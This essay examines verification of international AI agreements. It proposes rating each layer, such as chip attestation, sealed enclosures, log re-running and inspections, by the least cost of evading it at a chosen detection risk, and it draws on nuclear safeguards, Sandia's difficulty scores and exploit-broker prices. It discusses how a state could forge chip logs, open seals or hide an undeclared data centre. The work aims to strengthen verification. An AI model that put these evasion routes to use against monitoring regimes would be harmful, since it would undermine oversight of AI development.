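# Measuring AI verification by what it costs to evade, instead of by the probability of detection

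## What does it mean to rate a verification layer by the cost of evading it?

Verification lets each party to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping to it. In nuclear arms control it has meant inspectors, seals, cameras and satellites. Governments have signed no treaty that limits the development of advanced AI, but researchers have drafted several. The drafts mostly rely on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, running for months in data centres, and inspectors can count these chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chose to account for chips because electricity has too many other uses, while algorithms and data take up too little space to track.

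Draft agreements differ in what they would forbid. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits, usually in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The strictest would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, while the two most permissive would set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Baker and colleagues list rules that could apply to the models themselves: compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, halts on further development, disclosure of the computing power used, and limits on military models. An agreement might also restrict research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms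 for checking compliance.

### Layers and detection probabilities

A verification layer is one method of checking compliance that can catch a violation by itself. Baker and colleagues use "layer" more strictly, to mean a set of mechanisms that together cover every way of cheating they identify: lying about what a declared data centre did, honestly declaring work that the rules forbid, running undeclared extra work in a declared data centre, and operating an undeclared data centre. They describe six such layers. One uses the chip's own security features, which log its activity and produce attestations, signed statements about what hardware and software the chip is running. Two use separate devices in the data centre. Network taps copy a sample of the traffic between chips. Sensors record power draw and similar quantities, while trusted computers re-run parts of the logged work to check that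 the results match. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

Several of these need tamper-evident hardware, built so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. A sealed enclosure around a server is one example. It is also a layer in the looser sense of the word, since a broken seal is evidence that doesn't depend on the chip inside. Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent, so a single flaw might still defeat two or more of them. They also expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research and testing is done. More than a year later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

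The evader is the party that breaks the agreement and tries to avoid detection. Inspectors and analysts usually rate a verification layer by its detection probability, the chance that it exposes a given violation within a stated time. This practice comes from nuclear inspection. The basic document on nuclear safeguards set the goal of "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material but did not define either phrase. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts how an expert group turned the phrases into numbers for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. The group submitted four numbers in 1977: how much material matters, how soon inspectors should notice its loss, with what probability, and how often they may raise a false alarm. For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kilograms.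 The current edition of the agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) still gives a required detection probability for the diversion of one significant quantity within a period of time as its example of a performance target.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the approach to AI. In his design, inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs to check whether any took part in a forbidden training run. If 500 of 10,000 chips took part and the inspectors examine 60, the chance of finding at least one of the 500 is about 1 − 0.95^60, or 95 percent. This holds only if the logs on those chips are truthful. An evader who can forge the logs may bring the chance close to zero, but forgery takes engineers, laboratory equipment and time. The total cost of these, in money, can serve as the layer's rating.

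### From cost to break to cost to evade

A measure of this kind already existed in the economics of computer security. Schechter (2002) was worried that software buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, which gave vendors little reason to invest in security. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, he proposed rating each product by its cost to break, which he defined as the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in that system".

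Schechter took the idea from cryptographers, who judge a cipher by estimating what an adversary would spend to break it with the cheapest current equipment and the best known technique. They can then compare that amount with the value of whatever the cipher protects. In Schechter's example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who is after money. He proposed measuring the cost of breaking ordinary software by offering rewards for reported flaws, a practice now known as the bug bounty.

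In the definition, "lowest" means that the cheapest way to evade the layer determines its rating, however strong the rest of the system is. The cost is "expected" because a search for flaws may succeed in an afternoon or find nothing for months, so the rating averages over good and bad luck. "Anyone" means that the rating is based on the most efficient attacker, since a less capable one could buy the finished exploit from them.

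Writers on AI verification already reason in a similar way. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposal to attach secure monitoring devices to AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the standard that circumvention should cost most actors more than they gain from it in most circumstances.

Schechter's definition does not fit a treaty as it stands, though. Breaking into a computer succeeds at the moment the exploit works. A treaty violation is a project lasting months, spread over thousands of chips, and it has to stay secret for the whole of that time. Shavit models the evader as what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. For such an evader, training the forbidden model and getting caught counts as failure. The cost to evade therefore needs a limit on the risk of exposure:

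**C(q) = the least cost of carrying out violation V within time T while the probability of detection stays at or below q.**

Written as a minimisation, with p standing for an evasion path:

C(q) = min { cost(p) : p completes V within T, and P(detection within T | p) ≤ q }

An evasion path is one complete way of committing the violation, including every layer that the evader must defeat along it. Nuclear inspectors use a similar concept, the acquisition path. In an example from the IAEA, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the product into plutonium metal at an undeclared site. An AI evader might forge attestations and open sealed enclosures at a site the inspectors know. Or it might build another site underground and pump the waste heat into a lake, an evasion technique that Wasil and colleagues list. The cost of a path is everything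 the evader spends because of the violation. At a known site the chips are already installed, so most of the added cost is for deception. For a secret site, the evader must pay for separate chips, a building and a power supply.

It follows from the formula that C(q) falls or stays level as q increases, because any path that meets a stricter limit on risk also meets a looser one. If no path brings the risk down to q, however much the evader spends, C(q) is infinite. The evasion cost curve plots C(q) for every level of risk q that the evader might accept.

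Baker and colleagues use a different rule for finding the weak point of a regime. They argue that a rational evader takes the route least likely to be detected, so the regime's detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part. They note that this rule may fail if one route is much more expensive than another. The cost to evade is meant for that situation, because it identifies the cheapest route at a fixed level of risk.

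### Why the violation, the time and the risk come first

A bare statement that some layer "costs $50 million to evade" has no definite meaning.

The cost of evading a layer depends on the violation being hidden. Misusing a hundred chips for a week is different from misusing ten thousand for half a year, and some layers add no cost to the smaller violation. Baker and colleagues doubt that power sensors could reliably expose small-scale use of a model, because it could fall within the sensors' margin of error. The manner of the violation also matters. Nuclear inspectors distinguish taking a significant quantity of material at once from taking it in many small portions, because different checks expose the two.

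The cost of evasion also depends on how long a violation lasts. Suppose each monthly inspection independently has a 20 percent chance of exposing a forbidden training run. A one-month run faces a 20 percent risk of exposure, and a six-month run faces 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74 percent. An evader who wants to keep the risk of the six-month run under 20 percent must pay to make the inspections less likely to expose it.

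The period T within which detection counts as a success also has to end before detection comes too late to help. The IAEA estimated that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into finished bomb components in about 7 to 10 days, yet its goal was to detect the loss of such material within one month. An alarm on day 25 would meet that goal but come too late, and Cochran reasonably found the goal puzzling. The problem is worse for AI because, as Shavit points out, once a forbidden training run has ended, people can copy the resulting model without anyone being able to detect it. If the purpose of the agreement is to stop such models from being created, a T that extends well past the end of training will make the layer look better than it is, because late detections will count as successes.

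The variable q describes how much risk the evader will accept, and no inspector can set it. A government that expects a diplomatic protest if caught may accept a 50 percent chance of detection, while one that expects sanctions or an air strike may want the chance below 5 percent and will have to spend much more on concealment.

A cost to evade still depends on probability, because q is part of its definition. Somebody has to estimate the chance of detection along each path before anyone can tell whether the path qualifies. Schechter's measure also involves probability, through the word "expected", but a software attacker can at least test whether an exploit opens the system. Someone evading a treaty has no such test, because inspectors who stay silent may have noticed nothing or may still be collecting evidence. A dollar figure therefore rests on an estimate of detection that it doesn't show,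 and it can be no more reliable than that estimate.

### Fixed and per-unit costs

In a footnote to his $1,000 example, Schechter adds that the system protects $100 only if the thief cannot spread the cost of the attack over ten or more thefts. A method that costs $1,000 to develop and almost nothing to repeat breaks even at the tenth $100 theft.

The same distinction applies to AI verification, where a violation involves many copies of the same chip. The fixed cost is what the evader spends once to develop a way to defeat a layer, such as finding a flaw in the firmware that produces attestations. The per-unit cost is what the evader spends each time it uses the method on a chip, seal or site, such as the labour of opening an enclosure and closing it without a trace. If F is the fixed cost, u the per-unit cost and n the number of units, defeating the layer costs F + u·n in total, or F/n +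 u per unit. A layer with a high fixed cost and a low per-unit cost is therefore a much greater obstacle to a small violation than to a large one, which spreads the fixed cost over more units.

### An invented site

The following case is an invention, with round figures chosen for easy arithmetic. None of them is an estimate of any real layer.

A state has declared a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. The violation V is a forbidden training run that occupies all of them for six months, and T is two years from the decision to cheat, which leaves time for preparation. If the chips are like Nvidia's H100, which peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, and run at 40 percent of that peak, the training run would use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Two of the four proposals with numerical limits would ban a run of that size. The risk q is not fixed, because the evader chooses it.

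Three layers protect the site:

| Layer | Fixed cost to defeat | Cost per chip | Total for 10,000 chips | Chance of catching the violation if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | $5M | $1,000 | $15M | 0.5 |
| Sealed enclosures | $10M | $3,000 | $40M | 0.6 |
| Inspection with re-running of logged work | $20M | none | $20M | 0.7 |

"Left alone" means that the evader has done nothing to defeat the layer. Once the evader has paid the full cost, the layer catches nothing. Defeating inspection has no per-chip cost because the evader pays only to work out how to fake a log that survives re-running, and the same method then works for every chip. The cost per chip of defeating attestation falls with scale, from $51,000 for a violation on 100 chips to $1,500 for one on 10,000. The higher figure exceeds the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues take as the price of an H100.

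If attestation were the only safeguard, its evasion cost curve would have a single step. An evader willing to accept a risk of 0.5 or more would pay nothing to defeat it, and one who wanted a lower risk would pay $15 million.

People at the site may also reveal the violation. In the example, they do so with probability 0.1 however much the evader spends, so C(q) is infinite for any q below 0.1. A constant probability is a crude model of human behaviour. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and they observe that defeating technical layers brings still more people into the secret. Careful vetting and surveillance of a small team would make disclosure less likely.

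The evader can also leave the declared site alone and build a secret one elsewhere for $600 million. Half of that would buy 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, and the rest would pay for the building, power, cooling and disguise. Disguise would be a real expense, because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that such a site would draw about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually spot a data centre of that size by its cooling equipment if nobody has tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that an owner who did try could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

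## Why would anyone prefer a cost to a detection probability?

The invented site came with figures for each layer's chance of catching the violation and the cost of defeating it. At a real site, an analyst would have to find both. The argument for concentrating on costs, and rating layers by them, is roughly as follows. Nobody has tried the proposed AI layers against a determined state, so there is no record of how often they detect violations. The evader will study a layer before choosing how to attack it, so the probability of detection depends on a choice the inspectors cannot see. A cost, however, breaks down into people, time, equipment and access, and engineers can examine each of these.

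These premises are largely true. But the missing record and the evader's freedom to choose are weaker reasons to prefer a cost than they seem, because they also make costs harder to estimate.

### The missing record

No AI treaty is in force, so there are no violations, caught or missed, to count. Nuclear security had a similar problem fifty years ago. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the study of American reactor safety that established probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a plant's parts. When others proposed extending the method to deliberate attacks, Rasmussen objected that estimates of the probability of an attack could not meet its statistical requirements. Later reviewers came to similar conclusions, according to Durán, Wyss and colleagues in *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*.

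Even a long record can mislead when the attackers choose their targets. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, invent a history of 2,111 attacks of two types. Type A succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B only 11 percent, so a defender with money for one improvement would strengthen the defences against A. But type A looked easier because elite teams had carried out most of the A attacks and almost none of the B attacks. Both groups did better with B. Elite teams succeeded in 50 percent of their A attacks and 91 percent of their B attacks, and ordinary teams in 5 and 10 percent. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and the attackers move to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A seal's good record against thieves and careless staff could mislead treaty inspectors in the same way.

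Some detection probabilities don't depend on a track record, though. Shavit's 95 percent follows from random sampling and would hold on the first day of a treaty. Only the truthfulness of the chips' logs and the cost of forging them are untested, since nobody has yet had to forge them under treaty inspection. That is a reason to distrust any figure for an untried layer, including a figure in dollars.

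### An evader who does research first

Brown and Cox criticised the US Department of Homeland Security for asking experts to estimate the probability of each kind of terrorist attack. An attacker can learn of such an estimate and act on it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, based on how technically difficult each would be. An attacker who knows the ranking may skip the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, skip the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, and choose the middle one. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely then have a probability of zero.

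Their main example works even if the estimates stay secret. An attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

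If the attacker has to choose without knowing whether B would work, it chooses B. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and splitting the protection saves 480,000. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 0.6 probability that it learns B will succeed and uses it. Otherwise it turns to A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the protection now saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30 and 60 percent were correct but still led to the wrong decision, because they left out what the attacker could learn.

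This argument is about the probability of an attack, but another invented case shows that it also applies to the probability of detection. Inspectors have sealed some server enclosures, and an evader knows two methods of opening them. The inspectors judge that each method has a 50 percent chance of leaving a trace they would find, independently of the other, so they put the layer's detection probability at 0.5. The evader buys a few dozen enclosures of the same model and tries both methods in a laboratory. With probability 0.25, both leave traces and the evader gives up. With probability 0.75, at least one leaves none and the evader uses it. The inspectors were right about each method, but they will never detect a violation, because the evader only goes ahead with a method it knows they can't detect.

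A cost estimate has the advantage that it would include the evader's research, since the laboratory, the engineers and the practice enclosures are all part of the fixed cost of defeating the seal. But inspectors can also calculate a detection probability by assuming that the evader has made its best choice. Brown and Cox recommend something close to this, called robust optimisation, in which the defender lists every set of probabilities consistent with what it knows and chooses the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. This method does not require an estimate of the attacker's costs.

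A worst-case detection probability needs some limit on the evader's means, because with unlimited money an evader may be able to bring it close to zero for every layer. An analyst can fix a budget and find the lowest detection probability the evader can achieve with it, or fix an acceptable risk of detection and find the smallest budget that achieves it. Both answers come from the same evasion cost curve. The evader's freedom to choose is therefore a good reason to assume they make their best choice, but only a weak reason to express the result in dollars.

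Publication undermines a cost estimate less than it undermines a detection probability. An evader who reads that an evasion path costs $40 million still faces the same equipment prices, although a detailed estimate may help it find the path.

### What engineers can inspect

The strongest reason is that a cost can be broken into parts. For the sealed enclosure, an estimate would list how many engineers the job takes, what training they need, how many months they work, which instruments they use and how many enclosures they ruin while practising. Other engineers can check these entries against salaries, price lists and their own experience, and someone who disagrees can point to the entry that looks wrong. They have much less to check when a panel judges that a seal will catch tampering with probability 0.6. Brown and Cox complain that experts often give different probabilities and that nobody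 can reproduce them independently.

Money also provides a common unit. *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications* (Julisch, 2009) lists measures then in use, including the time needed to break a password, the number of known flaws and the percentage of systems with up-to-date software. Managers could hardly compare or combine these without a shared unit. The costs of defeating a seal and forging an attestation can at least both be measured in dollars.

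A list of parts is limited because it describes an attack somebody has already thought of. Engineers can estimate fairly well what it costs to carry out a known attack, but they have much less evidence for estimating what it costs to discover an unknown one. For an untested layer, discovery may be most of the cost.

### Sandia's difficulty scores

Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme, developed a method that makes a similar switch. Risk analysts usually describe a scenario by what happens, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. In *Risk-based cost-benefit analysis for security assessment problems*, Wyss, Clem and colleagues (2010) proposed keeping the scenario and its consequences but replacing likelihood with a measure of how difficult the adversary's most advantageous attack would be to carry out.

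Durán and colleagues describe the steps in a later version for nuclear facilities. Analysts choose an attack scenario in which the adversary's chance of success exceeds a threshold, and work out the people, materials and knowledge it requires. They then score it on twelve dimensions. Six describe preparation: the number of outside attackers, their training, the organisation supporting them, the availability of their tools, the number of insiders, and the security controls on insiders. The other six describe execution: ingenuity, alertness to passing opportunities, stealth, the commitment of the outsiders, the risk the insiders must take, and the complexity of the operation. On each dimension, they assign the lowest of five levels at which the attack could still succeed.

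Wyss, Hinton and colleagues (2011) described the levels in a presentation with the same title as the 2010 paper and gave them scores that tripled at each step. Durán and colleagues replaced these scores with whole numbers from 0 to 4.

| Level | Capability required | Skills required | Score in 2011 | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Available legally | None | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Like that of ordinary criminals | Days of training | 3 | 1 |
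| 3 | Like that of organised crime | Months of training | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | Like that of a large corporation | Years of training | 27 | 3 |
| 5 | Backed by a state | Several years, such as an advanced degree | 81 | 4 |

In the later version, analysts square the twelve scores, add them and take the square root, so the result ranges from 0 to √192 (about 13.9). Managers can then look for the easiest attack at each site and spend first on defending against attacks that are both easy and very harmful.

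Sandia's researchers had several reasons for switching from likelihood to difficulty. Estimates of the likelihood of a rare attack can be wrong by orders of magnitude, and the true value may shift with political events that the analysts never hear about. Difficulty is a property of the target and changes more slowly. It also fits how attackers plan, since they either gather enough resources to be fairly sure of success or pick a target within their means. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, still argued that a risk figure based on the probability of attack is "likely not useful" for managing risk.

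Another reason applies more directly to verification, because it concerns the probability that a defence works. Security planners usually rate a site by its chance of defeating a specified attacker, called the design basis threat. Durán and colleagues object that this rating is far too sensitive when the specified threat is near the limit of what the site can defeat, and hardly sensitive otherwise. Imagine a site whose guards almost always defeat seven attackers and almost always lose to nine. If the specified threat is eight, adding or removing one attacker changes the rating completely. If it is four, the owners could strengthen the site until it withstood fifteen attackers and the rating would barely move. A measure of how much the attacker needs would show the improvement. Detection probabilities may have the same problem. If a layer reliably catches a team with $1 million, its detection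 probability against that team is about the same whether evading it takes $2 million or $200 million.

The method still relied on probability, and so does the cost to evade, because somebody must judge whether a scenario passes the threshold for success.

A difficulty score is not a cost either. Durán and colleagues deliberately left funding out of the dimensions, reasoning that money matters through what it buys, such as better tools. The totals also depend heavily on the choice of scale. In a 2011 presentation, Wyss and colleagues scored the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing by adding up thirteen dimensions. Four were at level 2 and the rest at level 1, for a total of 21 out of a possible 1,053. On that scale, an attack that needs one state-level capability and is otherwise trivial scores 93, while an attack that needs five capabilities at the level of organised crime scores 53. On the later scale,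 the first attack scores 4 and the second about 4.5, which makes the first slightly easier. The method provides no way to decide which order is right, and Wyss and colleagues described quantifying difficulty as a subject of ongoing research. Dollar costs would avoid this problem because they can be added without choosing a scale.

The scores can still be useful for finding weak points. Durán and colleagues applied them to 14 scenarios for a generic small nuclear reactor. Attacks that would melt the core were generally rated very difficult. The one exception was rated moderately difficult, and a simple change to the reactor building could fix that weakness.

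### Proving a maximum and proving a minimum

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one successful attack proves a system insecure, but no number of years without one proves it secure, because an attack may still come. No observation can therefore refute the claim that a system is insecure. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and a critic could still insist that someone will guess it eventually. These irrefutable warnings are Herley's main concern, because people use them to justify precautions that no evidence can ever show to be unnecessary.

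The claim "Evading this layer costs at least $50 million" means that the layer is secure against everyone who spends less. One success for $2 million would refute it, but a hundred failures at $40 million each would not prove it, because the next team may have a better idea. C(q) is a minimum over evasion paths, so any path that works sets an upper bound on it. To establish a lower bound, an analyst would have to rule out every cheaper path, including those that nobody has imagined, and no experiment can do that.

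Cryptographers do prove minimums of a sort, but only by assuming that no attacker can do certain calculations. A successful attack can show that such an assumption is false. Probably no assumption about seals or power sensors has survived as much scrutiny as those behind the standard ciphers.

To prove a maximum cost of evasion, a demonstration has to match the violation. A team that opens one enclosure in a laboratory has proved a maximum for opening one enclosure, not for hiding a six-month training run on 10,000 chips. The team must also show that the risk of detection stays below q, and a single success is weak evidence of that. If inspectors miss all of ten independent attempts, the true detection probability could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 5 percent takes 59 attempts without a detection.

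None of this is a reason to return to detection probabilities. "At least 90 percent against any evader" is also a claim about every possible path, and nobody can prove it by experiment either. Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a claim could fail. One such claim would be that five engineers with $1 million, six months and ten practice enclosures will not open one without leaving a trace that inspectors find. A test could show that this claim is false. If the engineers fail, the result supports the claim for teams like theirs but doesn't show what a different team could do. An unclaimed bug bounty offers looser evidence of the same kind.

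Verendel (2009) raises a different objection in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*. He surveyed work from 1981 to 2008 on measuring security in numbers and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had applied techniques from fields such as economics and reliability theory but had rarely checked the results against data from systems in use. Sandia's difficulty scores are open to the same criticism, because Durán and colleagues report no comparison with real or staged attacks.

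A claimed minimum cost is especially hard to validate. Researchers would need to test the estimation method on cases where they knew the true minimum, and Herley's argument implies that experiments cannot provide such cases. They can validate estimates of a maximum more easily, by predicting what a particular attack will cost, paying a team to carry it out and comparing the prediction with the actual cost.

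The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* replied that Verendel had applied the wrong standard. Nobody can represent health correctly with numbers, yet doctors measure many useful aspects of it. That seems right, and by the same reasoning a rough estimate of the cost to evade could still help a government choose between two seals. The reply does not supply the missing comparisons, however. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) is compatible with both positions. It argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. On that view a minimum cost is a conjecture, and how much to trust it depends on how hard people have tried to refute it.

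### How AI verification reports express confidence

Reports on AI verification mostly express confidence in words rather than probabilities. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as "unclear". They say that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews on how well the accomplices can lie. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate six example agreements twice, once for today and once for after five years of serious effort. The rating for rules on computations in data centres goes from "No" to "Yes", for detecting and responding to computational emergencies from "No" to "Maybe", and for regulating AI-enabled weapons from "Very limited" to "Limited". Probabilities appear mainly where they can be derived from sampling theory, as in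 Shavit's calculation.

Ratings in words may be the honest choice for layers that nobody has built, but they are hard to test. Herley warns that conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" are so elastic that nobody can show they have been met. The ratings by Harack and colleagues have a similar problem. An evasion that cost $5 million would presumably show that a "Yes" was wrong, but one that cost $5 billion might not, and the rating doesn't specify a cutoff between the two.

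## What do exploit-broker prices measure?

A dollar figure would supply the missing cutoff, and one market already puts prices on defeating protections. Governments and spyware companies buy zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the product's maker doesn't know about. Some exploit brokers, the firms that buy exploits from researchers and resell them, publish what they will pay for each kind. These prices depend not only on the cost of breaking in but also on what buyers want, how many people can supply the exploit and what the contract promises. A $2 million offer for a way into an iPhone therefore doesn't necessarily mean that breaking into one costs about $2 million, and a rating for AI chips based on such offers would have the same problem.

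### How the market works

Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) interviewed brokers, security researchers and heads of hacking firms for *Mythical Beasts*. Some brokers sell directly to a government, while others sell to another broker, so an exploit may be resold several times and become more expensive. Taking over a modern phone requires a chain of exploits, one for each of its several layers of defence, but most brokers deal in single components of a chain.

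The buyers are intelligence agencies, armed forces, police and the companies that make spyware for them. Mark Dowd, founder of the exploit developer Azimuth Security, said in *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2024) that nearly every industrialised country that can afford such tools uses them.

Contracts are normally secret. Many of the known details come from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose emails leaked in 2015. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used the emails to reconstruct the company's dealings with more than a dozen suppliers. One was Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who sold exploits for Adobe's Flash player. He charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for one that left him free to sell the same exploit to others. The premium varied widely between sellers. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, an American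 broker, asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive.

Buyers usually paid in instalments. Hacking Team paid Toropov $20,000 at once for his first exploit, then $15,000 and $10,000 over the next two months, provided Adobe had not patched the flaw. When Adobe patched his third exploit within a month of the sale, Toropov supplied another one free. Sellers may also have to keep an exploit working. Dowd said that outsiders tend to overlook how large a burden this is, and that a new version of the target software can force the developer to rewrite crucial parts of the exploit. The agreed price may therefore include a warranty and maintenance as well as the exploit.

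A patch ends most of an exploit's value, but other events can too. A new defence may block the exploit even though the flaw remains, or a careless customer may use it where somebody notices. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days*, a review of attacks in 2022, reported that different attackers increasingly had exploits for the same flaws, so fixing a flaw used by one attacker often broke another's exploit.

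How long an exploit lasts is hard to measure because its owners keep it secret. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research institute RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) got rare access to a private research group's records of more than 200 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. They estimated that a flaw stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after its private discovery, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. Dowd's impression in 2024 was that exploits no longer lasted as long as they had a decade earlier.

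### Advertised offers

Several brokers have published the most they will pay for a complete chain that takes over a phone remotely. The table gives dated examples.

| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2M | $2.5M |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3M | $3M |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20M | $20M |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5M to $7M | $5M |

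The dated figures for Zerodium and Crowdfense come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation of news reports, leaks and court records. It needs some care because its confirmed sales include exploits from Vulnerabilities Brokerage International that, as far as Tsyrklevich could tell, Hacking Team discussed but never bought. The offers have some independent support, since SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* gave the same maximums for both companies in 2023.

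All of these figures are maximums. Dowd said Zerodium's $2.5 million applied to a best case that almost no real exploit would match. A buyer wants to know which makes of Android phone the exploit works on, whether it can identify the phone before attacking, and whether a failed attempt freezes the screen. Getting an exploit that works 70 percent of the time to work 95 percent of the time on many models may take more labour than building it did.

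Dowd's example was Stagefright, a set of flaws in Android's media software. The flaws affected most Android phones, and commentators valued them in the millions. Leading public researchers worked on Stagefright for a long time without producing a stealthy, reliable attack by text message. One version worked only if the attacker sent about 2,000 messages and the phone's owner did nothing in the meantime.

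An offer also costs the broker nothing until someone delivers. In a single announcement in 2023, Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its maximum offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million and attributed the change to high demand. Phones had not become proportionally harder to break into. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, the company had reduced the offer to $2.5 million by August 2025.

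Offers may understate prices as well. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed. He had an obvious interest in explaining why his own figure was so much higher, but a vulnerability research firm told RAND something similar. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes a passage of RAND's study reporting that the firm charged three to five times Zerodium's 2016 list prices. The two figures come from different points in the supply chain, since Zerodium's list showed what it offered researchers, while the firm was describing what it charged its customers.

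### Completed sales

Far fewer completed sales are public. In one of the earliest detailed accounts, from 2007, the security researcher Charlie Miller described selling an exploit for the Linux operating system. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, an American agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on one version of Linux and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000. The highest bid was eight times the lowest, although the work behind the exploit was the same in each case.

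Hacking Team paid Toropov $45,000 for a Flash exploit in October 2013, $40,000 for a second in January 2014 and $39,000 for a third in April 2015. In 2014 it also bought an Adobe Reader exploit, advertised at $100,000, for $80,500 through the American broker Netragard. These prices may not be typical of what governments paid. Many established suppliers refused to sell to a private company, and Tsyrklevich found that some who would sell offered Hacking Team old or second-rate exploits at high prices.

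The FBI paid Azimuth $900,000 in 2016 for a way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, which cites a 2021 *Washington Post* report. This purchase is hard to compare with the broker lists because the FBI already had the phone, whereas the highest offers are for attacks that work remotely and require no action from the owner.

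The best-documented recent case is a theft by Peter Williams, the general manager of Trenchant, the exploit business that the defence contractor L3Harris had built out of Azimuth and another firm. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen Trade Secrets*. Trenchant had meant to sell them only to the American government and selected allies. The broker, Operation Zero, paid $1.3 million, according to Local 10's *Senior executive for Florida-based defense contractor sentenced in espionage case* (2026). A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero the same month and said the broker had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised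 user, according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026).

The average is about $162,500 per component. *Confirmed Historical Prices* compares this with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and concludes that the broker advertised 124 times what it paid. That comparison is unsound, because the offer was for a complete exploit chain against a phone and Williams sold separate components. Williams's contracts also promised millions of dollars, including later payments for support, so the $1.3 million may be less than the agreed price.

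### Why the price is not the cost

The RAND study found that turning a known flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. Assuming an exploit developer costs an employer $300,000 a year, 22 days of work costs about $18,000. Toropov's cheapest Flash exploit sold for more than twice that, without exclusive rights. RAND's announcement of the results, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), attributes most of an exploit's price to its inherent value, lack of supply and other factors rather than to labour.

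However, the 22 days cover only the labour after somebody has found an exploitable flaw. They leave out the search, including every search that fails. In slides for a talk about the study, Ablon (2017) listed the cost of developing an exploit as a subject that still needed research. She also warned that the results apply only to groups similar to the one RAND studied. The results date from 2016 or earlier, before AI tools began to change how people find flaws.

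Hacking Team's emails contain a small example of what a search can cost. From about May 2013 to January 2014, the company paid an Italian researcher, Rosario Valotta, €3,500 a month, or roughly €28,000 in total, to look for flaws in web browsers by feeding them malformed input. He produced many crashes, but few looked useful. Hacking Team's engineers then spent months trying to turn one Firefox crash into an exploit and failed. Judging by Hacking Team's records alone, the bug would have seemed unusable, but a more skilful team, at the French firm Vupen, used it to win a hacking contest in 2014.

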